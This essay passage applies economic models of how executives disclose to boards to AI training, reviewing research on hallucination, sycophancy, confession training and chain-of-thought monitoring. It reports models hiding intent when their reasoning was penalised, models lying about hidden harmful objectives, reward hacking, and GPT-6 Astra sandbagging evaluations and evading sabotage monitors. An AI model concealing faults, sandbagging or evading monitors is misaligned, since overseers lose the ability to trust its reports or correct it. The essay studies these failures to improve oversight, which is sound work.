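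The 2026 study also shows how developers might select for less candid models. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The scores below are averages per question, and the models were not told about the scoring.

| Model | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: with check | 1-point penalty: normal | 1-point penalty: with check |
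|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, while one who deducted a point for each error would adopt it.

Telling the models about the penalty helped somewhat, and they declined more questions as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

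Neither paper trained copies of the same model under different scoring rules, and GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the guessing comes from evaluation. Some false answers also originate before any reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training alone produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Scoring rules can help explain why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know".

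### When the approver doesn't know the right answer

The grader of a quiz also has an answer sheet, whereas someone who approves a plan usually has to judge it before anyone knows whether it will work. A penalty for bad plans can then apply only to the faults that the approver eventually discovers.

Suppose, as before, that the approver accepts 80% of the Quaker drafts that leave out the bottlers and 60% of those that mention them. Approval is worth 1 point. With probability d, the approver discovers the omission, rejects the draft and deducts L points. Leaving out the bottlers is then worth

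0.8(1 − d) − dL,

while mentioning them is worth 0.6. If the approver discovers 10% of omissions, the penalty has to be at least 1.2 points to make disclosure worthwhile. If it discovers only 2%, the penalty has to be at least 9.2.

The approver could instead accept more of the drafts that admit the problem. If it accepted 79% of them, even a 2% chance of discovery would be enough without any deduction. But the purpose of learning about the bottlers is to turn down bad bids, so the approver would lose much of the benefit if it ignored what it learned. It faces the same difficulty as Adams and Ferreira's board, unless it can reward honest reports separately from its decision on the plan.

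Evaluators can also discourage disclosure by mistaking confidence for quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that reward models inherit this preference, and that using language models as judges makes the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics. An approver with this bias would penalize a proposer for expressing doubt, even if the approver were not meant to be strict.

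### Evaluators who like agreement

An evaluator may also reward a system for agreeing with it. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a language model endorses a user's mistaken belief. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across several kinds of writing task. Human ratings of the kind used in training also tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

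Shapira and colleagues use proofs to explain how training could turn a modest preference like this into a strong habit. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also point out that training can amplify a bias but doesn't create it, so the source must be the reward. If raters prefer agreement, a reward model that imitates them will score it higher too. If the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, it would have the same bias only if the program were faulty.

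Sycophancy is closer to the behavior of Prendergast's "yes men", who repeat their boss's opinion, than to that of Adams and Ferreira's silent executive. The research on it also mostly concerns users who reveal a false belief in their question, so it applies to the approval of plans only by analogy. It would apply more directly if the approver told the proposer what kind of plan it hoped to see. If Coca-Cola's directors had asked an AI system to explain why Gatorade would sell well abroad, the question itself would have given the system a reason to leave out the bottlers.

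### Errors that models don't admit

When language models don't admit their mistakes, they can at first seem to be hiding what they know. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied three fairly small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only the cases where the model's answers to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that it had the information to recognize the mistake. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer. It took the answer back in between 1.5% and 26% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

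An executive who behaved like this would look dishonest. Yang and Jia tested whether the models were treating their answers as false without admitting it. They used other questions to train a simple detector to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was treating an answer as true. In most cases where a model failed to correct itself, the detector indicated that the model was treating the wrong answer as true at that moment. When they altered this activity to make the model treat its answer as false, it retracted the answer more than 70% of the time, but it almost never did so when they made it treat the answer as true.

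These models therefore seem to have failed to use what they had learned rather than concealed it. They resemble the executives in Dye's model who are silent because they have nothing to report. The experiment involved no approver and no penalty for admitting a mistake, so it didn't test whether strict evaluation makes models less candid. But its results do show that an approver shouldn't assume a proposer is hiding a fault just because the proposer can identify the fault when asked about it separately. Yang and Jia excluded models that reason at length before answering. Such models often correct themselves, so the low rates may not apply to them.

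An approver can use this result, though, by breaking a finished plan into factual claims and asking the proposer about each one separately. The answers may reveal mistakes that the proposer would never have mentioned, whatever the reason for its silence. A board can also question a chief executive point by point, but he will remember his proposal and try to stay consistent with it.

### Language models as senders and receivers

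Researchers have also begun to study language models in games of cheap talk. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) says cheap-talk theory predicts that players with different incentives will exchange only meaningless messages. Sobel and Crawford's model shows that this is too strong. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the theory more accurately.

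Both papers mainly study whether communication makes models' strategies more stable, so they offer little direct evidence on whether a proposer withholds facts from a strict approver. But both note that human senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, and that human receivers sometimes trust a message too much even when they know the sender is biased. Both treat it as an open question whether language models, which learn from human writing, share these habits. If language models share both, a strict AI approver would hear more from its proposer than Adams and Ferreira's model suggests, but it would also believe too much of what it heard.

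## Can an AI system be rewarded for candour separately from approval?

If an approver turns down plans because of the weaknesses they admit, training will teach the proposer to leave those weaknesses out. A firm with the same problem can give its chief executive advisers who have no power over him. An AI developer can similarly try giving a system one reward for its work and a separate one for reporting on it honestly. In tests, this has made models admit more of their faults. The board model predicts that the separate reward will stop working if the admissions are used against the proposer too often, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

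### A second report, scored only for honesty

In December 2025 Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke its instructions or policies. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* give the outline:

1. The model answers a request in the usual way.
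2. A separate system message asks it for a confession. The model has to report how well it followed its explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners or cheated, and what it was unsure about.
3. A second language model judges whether the confession is accurate.
4. Training rewards an accurate confession, however good or bad the original answer was.

Researchers ran confession training 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They used different examples for it than for training the model to perform tasks better, so the model never lost points on a task by confessing how it had done it.

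Suppose a firm used this method on the system that drafts the bid for Quaker. The system has left the bottlers out of a draft, and the firm asks it in a second prompt whether it omitted anything important. An honest report earns 1 point. If the judge catches a false report with probability d and gives it nothing, a false report earns 1 − d on average. Honesty earns more as long as d is above zero, because the system loses no points for admitting the omission. By contrast, an approver who discovered only 2% of omissions had to deduct at least 9.2 points for each one discovered to make disclosure worthwhile.

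A judge that catches few false reports would still make the system only slightly more honest. In the description of training used earlier, with β = 10 and half the reports honest at the start, the honest share would rise to only 55% if the judge caught 2% of false reports, but to 88% if it caught 20%.

The researchers tested GPT-5 in settings designed to make it misbehave, including questions about obscure facts, which can lead a model to make things up, and impossible problems, which can lead it to cheat. The trained model was much more likely to confess than the ordinary one. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, every observed failure to report a violation came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This fits Yang and Jia's finding that models often treat their own wrong answers as true, since a model can't report a fault it doesn't recognize. But a model that was good at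 concealment might also look confused, and according to the newsletter, the method won't detect all deception, especially by highly advanced systems.

The method also does not discourage the misconduct itself. A system trained this way could keep leaving the bottlers out of its drafts, as long as it admitted the omission when asked.

### Does honesty about small things carry over?

Rewarding candour separately is useful only if a model that learns to be honest when it has no reason to lie stays honest when it does have one. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested this with a simpler method, training models to imitate examples instead of rewarding them. The examples taught the models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked.

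In a harder test, the researchers then told each model to complete a task for a user while secretly pursuing a harmful second objective and avoiding being caught by monitoring. Afterwards, they questioned the model while it was under strong pressure not to disclose the objective. They measured detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of accusations that were correct. The trained models' answers gave a score of 0.98, which is what an interrogator would get by finding 98 of 100 hidden objectives and making two false accusations. The untrained model lied, giving a score of 0. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives, while the untrained model revealed none.

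This is good evidence that honesty can spread from trivial errors to serious ones, but it is less clear that it would spread to a proposer's omissions. These models had received their secret objectives as written instructions, so they had something definite to confess. A system that omits the bottlers because drafts without them used to score well has no such instruction, and may be unable to explain why it omits them. Researchers have begun to work on this harder case. In *Introspection adapters* (2026), cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Keshav Shenoy and colleagues train models to report behaviours they have learned.

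Leading developers have not solved the problem in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave this reason in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

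### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Developers can also get candour without asking for it. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models planning to subvert a task often wrote something as plain as "Let's hack", and that a second model reading this reasoning could flag the misbehaviour.

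When the researchers penalized thoughts that revealed an intent to misbehave during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when information passes between advisers and monitors. The reasoning was more informative when its readers could only observe it than when what they read affected the model's reward.

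By September 2026 OpenAI had turned this advice into a guideline. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. One of its guidelines, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use.

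A *grader* is a program or model whose scores affect the reward. A *monitor* looks for misconduct and alerts people, and it may read everything. Separating the two therefore loses less information than having separate boards for advising and monitoring, because the monitoring board never hears what the chief executive tells his advisers. An AI developer can read all of a model's reasoning, as long as it doesn't use what it finds to reward or punish the model.

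Even this separation can fail by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to see the reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning for recent models, and it investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT means chain of thought), by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, assesses the evidence that no such damage occurred and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. If the analysis is right, a limited leak can be harmless, as in the board model, but the analysis doesn't show how large a leak can be before it does harm.

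Training can also punish candour more slowly. The same guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their training environments. Suppose staff discover a new exploit by reading a model's reasoning, then adjust the grader to catch it. The grader never sees the reasoning, but the next model is still punished for something the last one revealed. This should do less harm than penalizing the reasoning directly, because a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better. But it can also avoid the penalty by finding an exploit the grader misses, and it then gains nothing by writing that exploit down.

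### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in innocent-looking text.

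OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. But the system card, the technical report published with the model, also describes a decline on its standard monitorability tests, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

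Earlier results were more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Researchers also tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by working through a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, and that further reinforcement learning made models worse at it. Forkast's figures rise sharply from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, though they may not be comparable with the 0.3%.

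Astra's less legible reasoning has possible explanations other than the graders. Astra uses a *looped* design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Forkast links the less legible reasoning to this design. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more cautious. Several feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, but didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. A more capable model may also need to write less down to solve the same problem. Astra's case therefore shows that a developer can lose sight of a model's reasoning, but it is weak evidence that strict evaluation was the cause.

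The decline also makes some of OpenAI's good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, and other tests support it. But Astra would also receive half as many flags if both models misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. To the extent that monitors rely on the reasoning, fewer flags can mean less misconduct or less candour, just as a board that hears little bad news may have a well-run firm or a secretive chief executive.

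OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

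Independent assessors may provide evidence on this question. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November, and one, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

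### What happens when developers act on a confession?

A confession is useful because somebody can act on it, but in the two-board model the chief executive stops confiding in the advising board if too much of what it hears leaks to the monitoring board. The Quaker drafts can show how a similar leak would affect an AI proposer.

As before, the approver accepts 80% of drafts that leave out the bottlers and 60% of those that mention them, and approval is worth 1 point. After writing the draft, the system reports on what it left out. An honest report earns another point, and so does a false one unless the judge catches it. But now, with some probability, an admitted omission reaches the approver, who rejects the draft, and the lost approval counts in training. The behaviour that earns most is then:

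| Chance that the judge catches a false report | No leak | 10% leak | 50% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Omits, then admits it | Omits and lies | Omits and lies |
| 10% | Omits, then admits it | Omits, then admits it | Omits and lies |
| 30% | Omits, then admits it | Omits, then admits it | Mentions the bottlers in the draft |

With a weak judge, a leak stops the system from confessing, as we would expect from the board model. With a good judge, a large leak means the system can no longer gain by omitting the bottlers and confessing later, so it does best to mention them from the start. Complete separation never achieves this, because it leaves the reward for omission in place. A developer could also make honesty worth more points, which is far cheaper than paying a chief executive to give up control. These are inferences from a simple example, and a real system might not learn the behaviour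 that earns the most reward.

If the system stops learning from what happens to its plans once training ends, the approver can read every confession and reject every bad plan without rewarding it for hiding the next one. No board can do this with a chief executive, who remembers what happened to his last proposal. The advantage would shrink if the system could tell training from real use, or if it had learned that approvers read confessions. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested.

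Using a model's confessions to retrain it ties candour to approval again. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train bad behaviour away, because this favours dishonest, malicious systems as well as honest, harmless ones. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, and ten misbehave, of which eight confess. If it discards those eight, only two of the remaining 92 misbehave, which is a real improvement. But confessions, which would have exposed 80% of the misbehaving versions before, would now expose none.

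Researchers could measure how much of this happens by training copies of one model to propose plans with known flaws. They would pass each copy's confessions to the approver at a different rate (0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the time) and let the resulting rejections count in its reward. They could then compare how many flaws each copy admitted, both in the plan and afterwards. Researchers can't make this comparison with chief executives, because they can't put identical copies of one executive under four different boards.
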